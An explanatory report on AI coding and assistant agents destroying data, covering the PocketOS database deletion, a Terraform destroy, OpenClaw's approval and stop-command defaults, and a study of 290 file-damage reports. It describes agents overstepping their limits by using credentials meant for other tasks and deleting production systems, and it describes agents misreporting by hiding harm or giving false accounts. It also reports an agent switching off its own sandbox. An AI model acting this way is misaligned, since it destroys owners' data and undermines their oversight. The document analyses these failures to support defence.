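More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. By then, the customers had gone a weekend without it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete, so early coverage that describes the database as permanently lost is out of date.

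Abdelwahab gives Railway's own explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps off-site "disaster backups" of every volume in case a data centre fails, even if the customer hasn't set up backups. The agent's request had also deleted the records of the ordinary backups, so those backups looked unavailable in the customer's dashboard.

When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could cancel the deletion. The API erased volumes immediately, so PocketOS did not have that chance. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions and delayed the deletion of backups too. It also promised to make each token's access level clearer to the person creating it. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, an employee confirmed the new delay to a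 worried customer, sungkhum, and another user said that keys with narrower permissions would still be welcome.

These changes protect against deleting a volume through Railway, but not against a command that erases data inside a running database. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data that way asked Railway for the same recovery PocketOS got. Railway replied that the cases were very different, because deleting a volume is an event in its own infrastructure, for which it keeps a snapshot. An agent with a database password could erase data inside the database without using Railway's API.

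### Who was responsible

Crane directs his strongest criticism at Railway. He writes that nothing in the process of creating the token warned him of its power, that the API required no confirmation, and that backups stored with the original data protect against very little. He says he would never have kept the token on disk if he had known what it could do.

Abdelwahab argues that users depend on the API to run an operation when a program requests it with a valid token, and that it did so here. Automated deployment scripts work this way and would stall if every call waited for a person. He also points out that Railway offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that Crane's token had the broadest access. He concedes that the process made this kind of token the easiest to create.

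The point about narrower tokens is weaker than it looks, because the levels Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it couldn't have managed the live service's domains. That required access to production, where the token could apparently delete volumes too. Crane needed a token limited to specific operations, and the only option on Railway's list with such detailed permissions was for third-party apps.

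Railway also knew that its API lacked the delay. Abdelwahab had described the delayed-deletion system in an earlier engineering post. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer asked for help with a missing volume in *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

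The best argument against Crane is that he left a production credential where a coding agent could read it. A user in sungkhum's thread wrote that anybody who didn't keep such a key "in a random file" should be fine. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) quotes Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, who asks why anyone would give an agent production credentials "without a circuit breaker". Crane didn't know how much the token allowed, which partly answers this criticism. But even a token limited to domains could have taken his customers' sites offline, so the agent shouldn't have had access to one of those either. He also had no recent backup outside Railway, and the documentation stated what happened to backups when a volume was wiped.

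Crane faults Cursor for advertising guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and for relying on prompt instructions that its own agent broke. He cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode that was supposed to keep the agent from acting. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic on the PocketOS deletion. In Cursor's defence, the agent used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, most of which are harmless. A filter would have needed knowledge of Railway's API to recognise this one as destructive. Crane does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running shell commands. If he had turned such a setting off, much of this criticism would apply to him instead.

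The model was asked to do a job in staging, but it took a credential meant for something else and deleted a volume without checking what was on it. It could have stopped and reported the mismatch, and a careful human engineer would have asked. Varadarajan replies that the agent "guessed wrong with root access", meaning unlimited rights, and that the access is the part people control. Crane's choice of model supports him, because Crane was already paying for what he considered the best model available, with explicit safety rules, and so could not have chosen a better one that Friday.

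The model made the first mistake, and Anthropic and Cursor have reason to make such mistakes rarer. Railway is more responsible for the extent of the damage, because it had already built a delay that would have made the deletion reversible but left it out of its API. Crane could have prevented the deletion by storing the token elsewhere, but Railway didn't offer a token limited to what the task needed.

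### Narrower credentials and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a token limited to the operations the task needs, because the service refuses everything else. This works only where the service offers suitable scopes, and, as Gmail and Railway show, the available ones often don't fit. The owner also has to predict what the agent will need and sign in again whenever a new task requires more. A refusal can also lead the agent to look for another token, as the PocketOS agent did when it hit a credential problem, so a narrow token is much less useful if a broad one is stored in a nearby folder.

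Short-lived tokens reduce the number of forgotten keys. Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a server that issues short-lived tokens after the owner signs in through a browser and picks the projects the agent may touch. No token stays on disk. If Crane's domain token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But expiry doesn't prevent mistakes made while a token is valid, and PocketOS lost its volume in nine seconds. An agent with a shell can also ignore the server and use any other credential it finds, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

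Short-lived tokens are especially inconvenient for a personal assistant that is supposed to work overnight, because the job stops when the token expires and nobody is awake to sign in. Many tools avoid this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that obtains new short-lived ones automatically. The January manual for gog describes the result as "authenticate once, use indefinitely". Google can end authorisations after seven days if an owner's app is still marked as being in testing, and OpenClaw's *Gmail OAuth Setup*, a guide on the project's hub for add-ons, tells owners to publish the app for permanent access. The advice is sensible for an assistant that has to keep running, but it removes the only expiry date the authorisation would have had.

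An owner can also give the agent its own accounts. If the agent has its own mailbox and the owner forwards selected messages to it, the agent can delete only the forwarded copies. Separate accounts also make it easier to tell the agent's actions from the owner's in a service's logs. But the owner has to maintain and perhaps pay for another account, and the agent is less useful because it can't search old mail that nobody forwarded.

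OpenClaw recommends a related arrangement for people who want to keep work and personal life apart, using two agents with separate sessions, workspaces and logins. By default, the two agents' credential databases are in the same home directory. A shell command from one agent could read the other's database unless a sandbox or a second user account on the computer separates them.

Keys can also stay outside the agent's environment. NVIDIA (2026) describes how NemoClaw, its software for running OpenClaw agents, does this for the key to NVIDIA's models. The agent sends its request without a key to a local gateway, which adds the key and passes the request on. The agent therefore can't copy the key into a log or use it for anything else. But it can still make any request that the gateway will forward. A gateway holding Crane's token would still have forwarded the request to delete the volume,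 unless it also checked the operation.

The simplest way to limit an agent's access to a production system is to keep the keys on a different machine. The agent can then prepare a change and test it in staging, but a person or a separate deployment system has to apply it. Crane's agent could not have reached his token under this arrangement, though he would have had to update his domains from another computer. A company with one live database can accept that inconvenience more easily than an OpenClaw owner, whose mailbox has no staging copy and whose agent is useful mainly because it works on the real mailbox.

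## Approval prompts, command filters and sandboxes

Even when an agent holds a powerful credential, the framework can stop a harmful command by checking it before it runs, limiting what it can reach, or asking the owner first. OpenClaw offers all of these protections, but by default it runs shell commands on the owner's computer without asking.

### From the model's output to the disk

Suppose a model tries to delete a folder called `old-notes`. If the framework has its own tool for deleting files, the model can call that tool with the folder's path. The framework's code performs the deletion, so it has the exact path and can apply a rule to it. For example, it might allow deletions inside the project folder and ask the user to approve any others.

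The model can instead request the shell command `rm -r old-notes`. Because `rm` isn't part of the framework, the framework can check only the text of the command before running it. A command filter compares this text with a list of patterns and then allows the command, refuses it or asks the user.

If the filter lets the text through, the framework passes it to the shell. The shell replaces abbreviations and wildcards with real paths and starts `rm`, which sends the operating system a request to remove each file. A sandbox works at this last step by making the operating system reject requests for files outside certain folders, whichever command sends them.

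In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that the major coding agents use approval prompts, command filters and sandboxes as guardrails. Each of the three leaves a gap in protection.

| Guardrail | What it checks | How a deletion gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on built-in tools | The tool and path in the call | The model uses the shell instead |
| Command filter | The text of the command | The model words the command differently, or a permitted program deletes the files |
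| Sandbox | Each request for a file | The file is in a folder the agent may change |

OpenClaw's *Exec tool* documentation warns that removing an agent's tools for writing and editing files does not make its shell read-only. To stop the agent from changing files through the shell, the owner has to remove the shell too or confine it to a sandbox without write access.

### What 290 reports of file damage have in common

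Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

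The reports cover 13 frameworks, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). These five are all commercial coding agents, and OpenClaw has no separate count, so the study is useful for comparison but isn't direct evidence about OpenClaw.

The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm; 49 as exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack; and 83 as weaknesses, or flaws with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

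| Where the cause lay | Reports | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Framework | 218 | Failed guardrail (147), rigid policy (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative prompt (31) |

The totals add up to 491 because many reports have more than one cause. A model may issue a wrong command, a filter may let it through, and the user may have switched off the prompt that would have shown it. The reports of model failures include 28 in which compaction removed instructions from the context and 38 in which the model ignored instructions.

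The agent itself rarely reported the problem. In 68% of the incidents and exploits where its reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

The figure of 218 includes many of the 83 weaknesses, which are often flaws in the framework itself, and people use GitHub issues to report software faults more than their own carelessness. It therefore doesn't show that frameworks cause three-quarters of accidents. The study is good evidence of how guardrails fail, but it can't show how often they fail because it doesn't count the sessions that went well.

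### Why a filter can't judge a command's effect

A command's effect depends on its text, the folder it runs in, the scripts and settings it reads, and the accounts it can use. A command filter checks only the text, so it gives the same result when the command is harmless as when it is destructive.

Different commands can also have the same effect. To prevent deletion, a filter would have to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete a file. Adding rules helps, but only to a limited extent. Zhong and colleagues counted 122 default rules in Copilot's filter, which has 5,600 lines of code, and 120 in Codex's. They attribute 52 reports to filters that could not recognise a command's effect, and 77 to agents using the shell to get around rules on built-in tools.

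In one reported case, Claude Code was cleaning up a project and tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell expands an unquoted `~` on its own to the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead. Quoting the name or running `rm -rf ./~` would have deleted the file. A filter could block this spelling, but the same directory has other names, including its full path and `$HOME`. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have blocked the deletion whichever name the command used.

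An allowlist is a stricter filter because it blocks every command that isn't on it. In the November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an entry names a program and can also restrict its arguments. If a command chains several programs, each one must match an entry. When the owner approves a script, OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to that file and refuses to run it if the file has since changed.

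An allowlist avoids the need to anticipate every way of writing a deletion, but a permitted program can still do more than one thing. An owner might allow gog, the mail program, so that the agent can search the inbox. Unless the allowlist entry also restricts the arguments, it permits gog's command for trashing messages too.

### The DataTalks.Club database

Alexey Grigorev lost a production database to a command that did not name anything it would delete. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file.

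Grigorev already used Terraform for the DataTalks.Club course platform, and he added the new site to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep them separate. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of any infrastructure and began to build everything again. He stopped it when he noticed the long list of new resources, but it had already created some duplicates.

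Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine so the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the resources individually.

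That command would have removed the duplicates if it had used the first state file. It used the old one instead and removed the course platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work.

Grigorev was watching, and he let the command run because the agent's reasoning looked logical to him. He would probably have approved it too if a prompt had shown him the same command and reasoning. Terraform has a more useful prompt, which lists everything it is about to delete and waits for the operator to type "yes". But Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step.

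Amazon's support staff found a backup that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent and on backups he hadn't fully tested. He now lets the agent write Terraform plans but reviews them and runs every command himself. He also turned on deletion protection, set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and scheduled a nightly job that restores a copy of the database to check that it works.

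### Why sandboxes are both too strict and too loose

A sandbox doesn't have to interpret a command's text, because it acts on what the command tries to do. However, somebody has to decide in advance which files and networks the agent may use, and the agent's needs change with each task. Zhong and colleagues link 41 reports to sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work.

Some of these sandboxes blocked legitimate work, including test suites, software builds and the use of a graphics processor. Frameworks then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turn the sandbox off. Commands can also run without the sandbox when the user hasn't turned it off. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands anyway. In one report in the study, Claude Code turned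 off its own sandbox with a command option, and no prompt appeared because the user had approved all shell commands.

A sandbox does not prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs to do its job. For example, an agent that can edit a project can also delete it, and an agent that has a password can leak it.

OpenClaw's container has the same trade-off. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* page (31 January 2026) describes a container that by default has no network connection and no access to the agent's normal workspace. This would have protected the files on Summer Yue's Mac mini, but an agent in that container couldn't have read her Gmail. If she had given the agent a network connection and gog's default token, it could have emptied her inbox from inside the sandbox, because her mail was on Google's servers.

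### Approval fatigue

Since rules, filters and sandboxes leave gaps, frameworks ask the user about doubtful commands. Zhong and colleagues write that a session can produce hundreds of these prompts. Answering 300 of them at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, a large part of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Nearly all the commands an agent asks to run are harmless. If one in a thousand would do damage, a user who answers 300 prompts a day sees a harmful one about every three days, after approving hundreds of others. Reading carefully almost never changes the answer, so people stop doing it. Security specialists call this approval fatigue. Login systems already had a similar problem, where an attacker with a stolen password sends repeated confirmation requests until the owner accepts one.

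Some users approve prompts without reading them. In one of the collected reports, a user did so repeatedly as Claude Code deleted configuration files with `rm -rf`. Others turn the prompts off, a setting widely known as YOLO ("you only live once") mode. Automatic approval contributed to the incidents in 80 of the 290 reports.

Faults in the frameworks make approval fatigue worse. According to several reports, Claude Code asked again about actions the user had already permanently allowed. Strict rules can also lead people to turn off a protection for one task and forget about it. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

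### What an informative prompt would show

Many approval prompts contain little useful information, even for a patient reader. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a single file. Codex asked for approval to run a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would have let it use that command to edit any file it could reach.

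An informative prompt would describe the effect.

| Command in the prompt | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|
| Codex's script | It changes "hello" to "replaced" in `/home/user/foo` |
| `rm -rf ~` | It deletes everything in your home directory |
| `terraform destroy` | It deletes the live database, network and servers |
| `python3 setup.py` | It runs a script, which may change any file you can change |

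The framework could write the second description by expanding the path before it asks for approval, and the third by getting the list from Terraform. The fourth is harder to write, because nobody can be sure what a script will do without reading or running it.

Zhong and colleagues tested this difficulty with 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a code formatter or an installer, also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code and Copilot each caused the damage in 10 of the 11. Gemini's agent caused it in 9 and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user for approval in all 11, but only to run the command outside the sandbox so that the task could finish. The prompt didn't mention the files that would be lost, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

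The researchers' solution is a file system that holds changes back for review and prompts the user about sensitive files only when a command tries to open them. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers per task from the user with this system and 0.9 without it. Copilot needed 1.3 and Gemini 2.2. Codex also needed 0.4, because it ran most commands in its sandbox without asking.

These numbers show that a framework can issue fewer approval prompts without failing more tasks. A script answered every prompt and always allowed the action, so the test didn't measure whether people give better answers to clearer questions.

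### OpenClaw's defaults in early 2026 and now

In early 2026, sandboxing in OpenClaw was optional, and when it was off, tools ran directly on the owner's computer. The January page described the container as "not a perfect security boundary", but one that limits the damage "when the model does something dumb".

OpenClaw's approval settings were confusing. Its reference for the shell tool listed "sandbox" as the default place to run commands, but noted that with sandboxing off, commands ran on the host, the owner's own machine. The approval settings applied to commands addressed to the gateway or to a paired device. A separate page on approvals, in the February documentation, showed an example policy that blocked commands by default. An owner could have read that page and still had an agent whose commands apparently ran without any check when sandboxing was off.

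By April the documentation was clearer and the stated default was more permissive. OpenClaw's April version of *Exec approvals* described running commands without approval as "now the default host behavior" unless the owner tightened the settings. If an owner turned prompts on but nobody could be reached to answer one, the April default let the command run. By July, OpenClaw had changed that fallback to refuse the command.

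OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, from September, states that sandboxing is off by default and that shell commands run on the gateway's machine without prompts. The November documentation still gives the same default for approvals. Owners can choose stricter modes that block all commands, run only those on the allowlist, or ask before running any that aren't on it.

OpenClaw also added an "auto" mode, in which a second model reviews commands that aren't on the allowlist. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes a reviewer that can allow a single low-risk command and passes anything doubtful to the owner. This should reduce the number of prompts, but the reviewer shares some of a filter's limits. It receives the command, its arguments, the working folder and some technical details, but the owner's instructions aren't listed among its inputs. It apparently couldn't tell, then, that trashing a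 newsletter would break a request to wait, though it might still refer a bulk deletion to the owner as too risky.

OpenClaw recommends more cautious settings than its default. In its July documentation, it advises owners to "prefer allowlists when possible", and its *Permission modes* recommends auto mode for coding agents that need access to the host. But when OpenClaw announced auto mode, it wrote, "We are not changing the default today."

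### Five hundred messages

Guardrails for files and shell commands don't cover everything an OpenClaw agent can do. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, set up OpenClaw in late January 2026 to send him a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and messaged random contacts, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

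The report doesn't explain what caused the agent to send the messages. A sandbox probably wouldn't have stopped them, because OpenClaw's gateway handles the messaging channels and runs outside the container. A filter that checked each message separately might have passed them all, since the harm came from how many there were and who received them. A list of permitted recipients and an hourly message limit would have contained both problems.

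Boyd later changed OpenClaw's code to add his own protections. "I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous," he said in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Steinberger replied that the software was "simply not done yet" and was meant for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing". That warning is reasonable for an unfinished project, but Boyd was a software engineer and still ran into trouble.

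### Whether to run an agent without prompts

There is a serious case for turning prompts off. People use a personal assistant so that it can work while they are asleep or busy, but the current fallback is to refuse a request if nobody answers the prompt. Prompts that the owner approves without reading offer no protection and can make the setup seem safer than it is. On a spare machine with no important files or accounts, a wrong command does little harm. OpenClaw's post recommends YOLO mode only for environments that are already isolated or trusted.

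Many OpenClaw installations don't meet that condition, because their owners have connected real mailboxes, messaging accounts and wallets. The default also applies to people who never chose it. Steinberger told Bloomberg that the main security breaches came from users who hadn't read the guidelines, which is a good reason to make the default safe for them.

The 80 reports of automatic approval can't show whether it leads to more accidents than answering prompts does, because nobody knows how many people run agents this way. How the accidents happened is stronger evidence against automatic approval. Yue was following her agent's messages and told it to stop as soon as she saw what it was doing. A single prompt before the first deletion would very likely have saved her mail without causing prompt fatigue.

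Users get approval fatigue when a framework asks about every action, so it should ask only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting mail, messaging a new contact or sending money. The framework can't reliably identify these actions from shell commands, but it can if the agent has a separate mail tool, because a call to that tool lists the messages to be deleted. The shell must then have no mail credential, or the agent can bypass the tool and its approval prompt.

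## Stopping a running agent and undoing its actions

When no check blocks a harmful command, the owner can still try to stop the run or undo what it has done. Summer Yue sent her agent four messages in three minutes while it was clearing out her mail, but it carried on. This may be because OpenClaw's code from that week treated a message as an order to stop only if the whole message was one of six recognised words.

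### Four messages in three minutes

In the screenshot Willison reproduces, Yue asked the agent what it was doing, then told it three times to stop. The table compares her words with the stop phrases OpenClaw recognised before and after a release that same week.

| Time | Yue's message | A stop command before the release? | After it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
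| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

Meanwhile the agent kept posting the shell commands it was running. One searched the inbox for up to 20 messages, and another included the comment "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it". Willison mentions no answer to Yue's question in his description of the screenshot. Yue doesn't describe in her post what she did when she reached the Mac mini, but stopping the gateway there would have kept the model from issuing more commands.

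The gateway checks whether an incoming message is a stop command before treating it as input for the model. According to OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, until late February the whole message had to be "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt", ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. An owner could also send `/stop`. "STOP" would have matched, but "STOP OPENCLAW" did not. The project's tests required that "stop please" not match.

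Strict matching keeps owners from accidentally ending jobs they only meant to adjust. If any message containing "stop" or "wait" ended the run, a correction like "Stop archiving the invoices" or an instruction like "wait for Anna's reply" would end it.

OpenClaw treated any message that matched nothing on the list as ordinary input and queued it. The default queue mode in early 2026 was apparently "collect", which a copy of the documentation in openskynet, an OpenClaw offshoot, still listed as the default that spring. In this mode, the framework holds new messages until the current run ends, then passes them to the model together. If Yue's agent used this mode, the model received none of her four messages while it was deleting her mail.

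This explanation is an inference, because Yue hasn't published her version or settings. Her agent could have been in "steer" mode, which passes messages to the model during a run, and the model could have ignored them. But a model that had received "What's going on?" would probably have answered, so the queue is more likely. If the queue was the cause, she could have stopped the agent from her phone by sending only "stop", though few people would guess that adding the program's name made the command ineffective.

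### How OpenClaw changed its stop commands

OpenClaw released a fix within two days of Yue's post on 23 February. The Openclaw Newsletter of 25 February lists both her accident and version 2026.2.24, which recognised more stop phrases. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of a message that now stops the agent. They don't mention Yue, but three of her four messages became stop commands, so the developers almost certainly worked from her screenshot. The release also ignored punctuation at the end of a message and added stop words in nine other languages.

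The October list of stop phrases in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* adds "halt" and no longer includes "wait". To stop a run, a message still has to consist of a listed phrase and nothing else. "Leave my inbox alone" isn't on the list, so the gateway would treat that order from a frightened owner as conversation.

What happens to such a message has also changed. realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026) reports that steering became the default with the release of 29 April. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, from November, describes what the built-in loop now does when an ordinary message arrives during a run:

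1. A command that is already running continues until it finishes.
2. If the model has requested several commands to run one after another, the framework skips those that haven't started. It tells the model that it skipped them because of an incoming message.
3. If the model has requested several commands to run in parallel, all of them run.
4. The model receives the owner's message with the results and decides what to do next.

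Steering is a clear improvement for a job made of many short commands, but it helps much less when a single command does all the damage. Yue's agent may have been running such a command, since its comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old" suggests a loop inside the shell command. If so, under today's default, an ordinary message would reach the model only after the loop had finished.

A stop command follows a different path that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. OpenClaw's *Command queue* also describes an "interrupt" mode, in which any new message aborts the run.

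| What the owner sends during a run | What happens to the run |
|---|---|
| An ordinary message in collect mode | It continues to the end before the model sees the message |
| An ordinary message in steer mode | The model sees the message after the current command or batch and may continue |
| Any message in interrupt mode | The framework aborts it and starts a new turn with that message |
| `/stop` or a listed phrase | The framework aborts it |

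Interrupt mode already existed in the spring. With it, Yue's question at 6:00 would have aborted the deletions, although the model could have resumed them after answering her. A follow-up such as "also check the spam folder" aborts the job too, but that inconvenience seems well worth accepting for a bulk job on a real mailbox.

OpenClaw warns that a request to stop in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped", whereas the stop command reports the actual outcome. When a stop applies to a whole session, the framework cancels waiting messages before it aborts the active run, because aborting the run first would let the next job in the queue start.

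Even after a successful stop, a command that the agent started in the background can keep running, because it is a separate process. Under the October instructions, the owner asks the agent to kill it, and so has to rely on the agent that caused the trouble to carry out one more command correctly. OpenClaw's web interface has a "Send now" link that interrupts some running tools without ending the run, but it doesn't stop background commands either.

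Commercial coding agents have a similar distinction. According to GitHub, Ctrl+C is a hard stop in Copilot, while Esc first closes an open permission request or clears waiting prompts and lets the current work continue. Esc cancels the work only if there is nothing else to dismiss, so a programmer who presses it once may not stop the agent.

### When stopping comes too late

The value of a stop command depends on how fast the damage accumulates. If an agent performs r harmful actions per second, the number it completes before it halts is roughly

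r · (time to notice + time to send the order + time for the order to take effect).

Suppose an agent trashes one email per second. An owner watching the chat might need 15 seconds to understand what is happening and five more to type "stop", and would lose about 20 emails. If the stop command fails and the owner needs four minutes to reach the computer, the loss is about 240. If the owner is asleep for seven hours, the agent has time to trash 25,200 emails, however well the stop command works.

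The calculation doesn't apply when one action does all the harm. The agent at PocketOS took nine seconds to delete the production volume, and Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens in a single transfer. Nobody could have recognised either mistake and typed a stop command in time. Stop commands help when somebody is watching and harm builds up through many small actions, as with mail deletions, unwanted messages or a growing cloud bill.

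A framework can reduce the damage from some accidents by limiting how fast an agent acts. If the mail tool allowed only ten deletions a minute, the owner who needed four minutes to stop the agent would lose 40 emails instead of 240. An owner who is asleep needs a fixed limit, such as a pause after 20 deletions until somebody approves more. Both limits have to be built into the tool or the service, not written in the model's instructions.

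The owner has to prevent a single destructive action or be able to undo it. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M replicated reported accidents and tested a confirmation step before risky actions. Five models caused no harm in 135 sessions with this step. But GPT-5.6-luna completed its task in only 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. The person confirming was simulated and approved only actions that the task called for. Real owners are prone to approval fatigue and would probably stop fewer mistakes.

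### Why harm goes unnoticed

Owners can only stop an agent if they know something is wrong, and the agent often doesn't tell them. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of file damage, mostly about commercial coding agents. In one, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Among the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it acknowledged the harm and apologised in only 21%, carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, and gave a false account in 11%.

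Wang and colleagues found the same problem in controlled tests. They used a program to check the final state of each simulated system and compared the result with the agent's last message. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%).

An agent can give a false report without intending to deceive. The model writes its summary from the transcript, and many commands leave no trace of damage there. The standard command for deleting files prints nothing when it succeeds, whether it has removed one temporary file or a year of photographs, so the model takes the lack of output as a sign of success.

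The agents in the replications also showed little sign of recognising danger beforehand, and an agent that hasn't recognised a hazard has no reason to mention it afterwards. A second model read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found none in which the agent named the hazard in its own text before acting. In 64 of the sessions, the agent had already received a tool result that showed the hazard.

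A reasonable check can miss some damage. Apple's iCloud can move a file's contents to its servers and leave an empty placeholder on the Mac. In one reported accident, Anthropic's commercial desktop agent, Cowork, reorganised a folder of these placeholders by copying them and then deleting the originals. The new folder contained every filename but none of the contents. When Wang and colleagues recreated the accident, two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, each repeated it in all three sessions. The copies passed a checksum, which tests whether two files are identical. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, did not make the mistake.

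Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of Zhong and colleagues' cases, later in 10% and never in 8%, counting only cases where it is known whether and when they noticed. When they never noticed, it was typically because the agent had silently leaked a password or key. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, since people don't report losses they haven't found. Deletion of code can go unnoticed for a long time if the error messages disappear along with the code.

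An owner shouldn't rely on the agent's summary, and can often check the result directly. Comparing the number of messages in the inbox before and after a job takes a few seconds and would reveal a mass deletion, but not an email whose text the agent had changed or a message it had sent to the wrong person.

### What an owner can undo

Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of reported file-damage cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable. Users lost all the affected data in 23% of cases and part of it in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for instance from backups, and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute, so 40% is probably too high for agent mistakes in general.

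The chance of recovery depends on the action and on where any other copy is.

| Action | How to undo it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Archive an email | Move it back to the inbox | Rarely |
| Move an email to the trash | Restore it | After the service or the agent empties the trash |
| Delete an email or file permanently | Restore a backup | If there is no backup, or the item is newer than the backup |
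| Delete a disk and its backups together | Ask the provider for a separate copy | If the provider keeps none |
| Send a message | Send a correction | If the recipient has already acted on it |
| Send cryptocurrency | Ask the recipient to return it | If the recipient refuses |
| Reveal a password or key | Replace it | If somebody has already used it |

Yue could probably have restored much of the mail her agent deleted. The comments in the agent's commands contain the word "trash", and Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days. She would have had to separate the agent's deletions from her own. The agent could also have deleted everything permanently with the permissions that OpenClaw's mail program requested by default in January.

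A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. At PocketOS, a single request to delete the original volume also deleted its backups. A copy in a separate account, with a credential that wasn't on the agent's computer, would have survived. A backup's age also matters, because restoring it loses any changes made since it was taken.

Programmers often rely on Git's version history, but the agent can delete that too, because it is stored in an ordinary folder. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git also misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore, which often include passwords and large data files. It can't restore changes that nobody had saved to the history.

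Messages and payments are harder to undo because other people are involved. The owner can apologise for an email the agent sent but can't make the recipient forget it. A bank may be able to reverse a mistaken payment, but a blockchain has no central authority that can do so, and only the recipient can return the money. The owner therefore has to cancel these actions before they take effect. Some email programs allow this by holding a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send".

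### How YoloFS holds back changes to files

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built to reduce approval prompts, uses the same idea. The agent works as if its changes were real, but YoloFS keeps them off the user's actual files until the user accepts them. The agent's commands run on YoloFS instead of the normal disk, so every attempt to read or change a file passes through it.

Suppose a command overwrites `notes.txt`, deletes `plan.txt` and renames `video.mp4` to `trip.mp4`.

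| The command's action | What the agent sees afterwards | What is still on the real disk |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites `notes.txt` | The new text | The old text |
| Deletes `plan.txt` | No such file | `plan.txt`, unchanged |
| Renames `video.mp4` | `trip.mp4` | `video.mp4`, under its old name |

YoloFS calls this staging. It stores the new text of `notes.txt` in a separate folder and keeps a map from filenames to their current contents. An entry in the map can point to a staged copy, to a file elsewhere on the real disk or to nothing. When the agent opens file p, YoloFS in effect applies the rule

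view(p) = map(p) if the map has an entry for p, and disk(p) otherwise.

In YoloFS, deleting a file only adds an entry that points to nothing. Renaming a large video requires no copying, because the new name can point to the old location. YoloFS also records each change in a journal that it can replay later.

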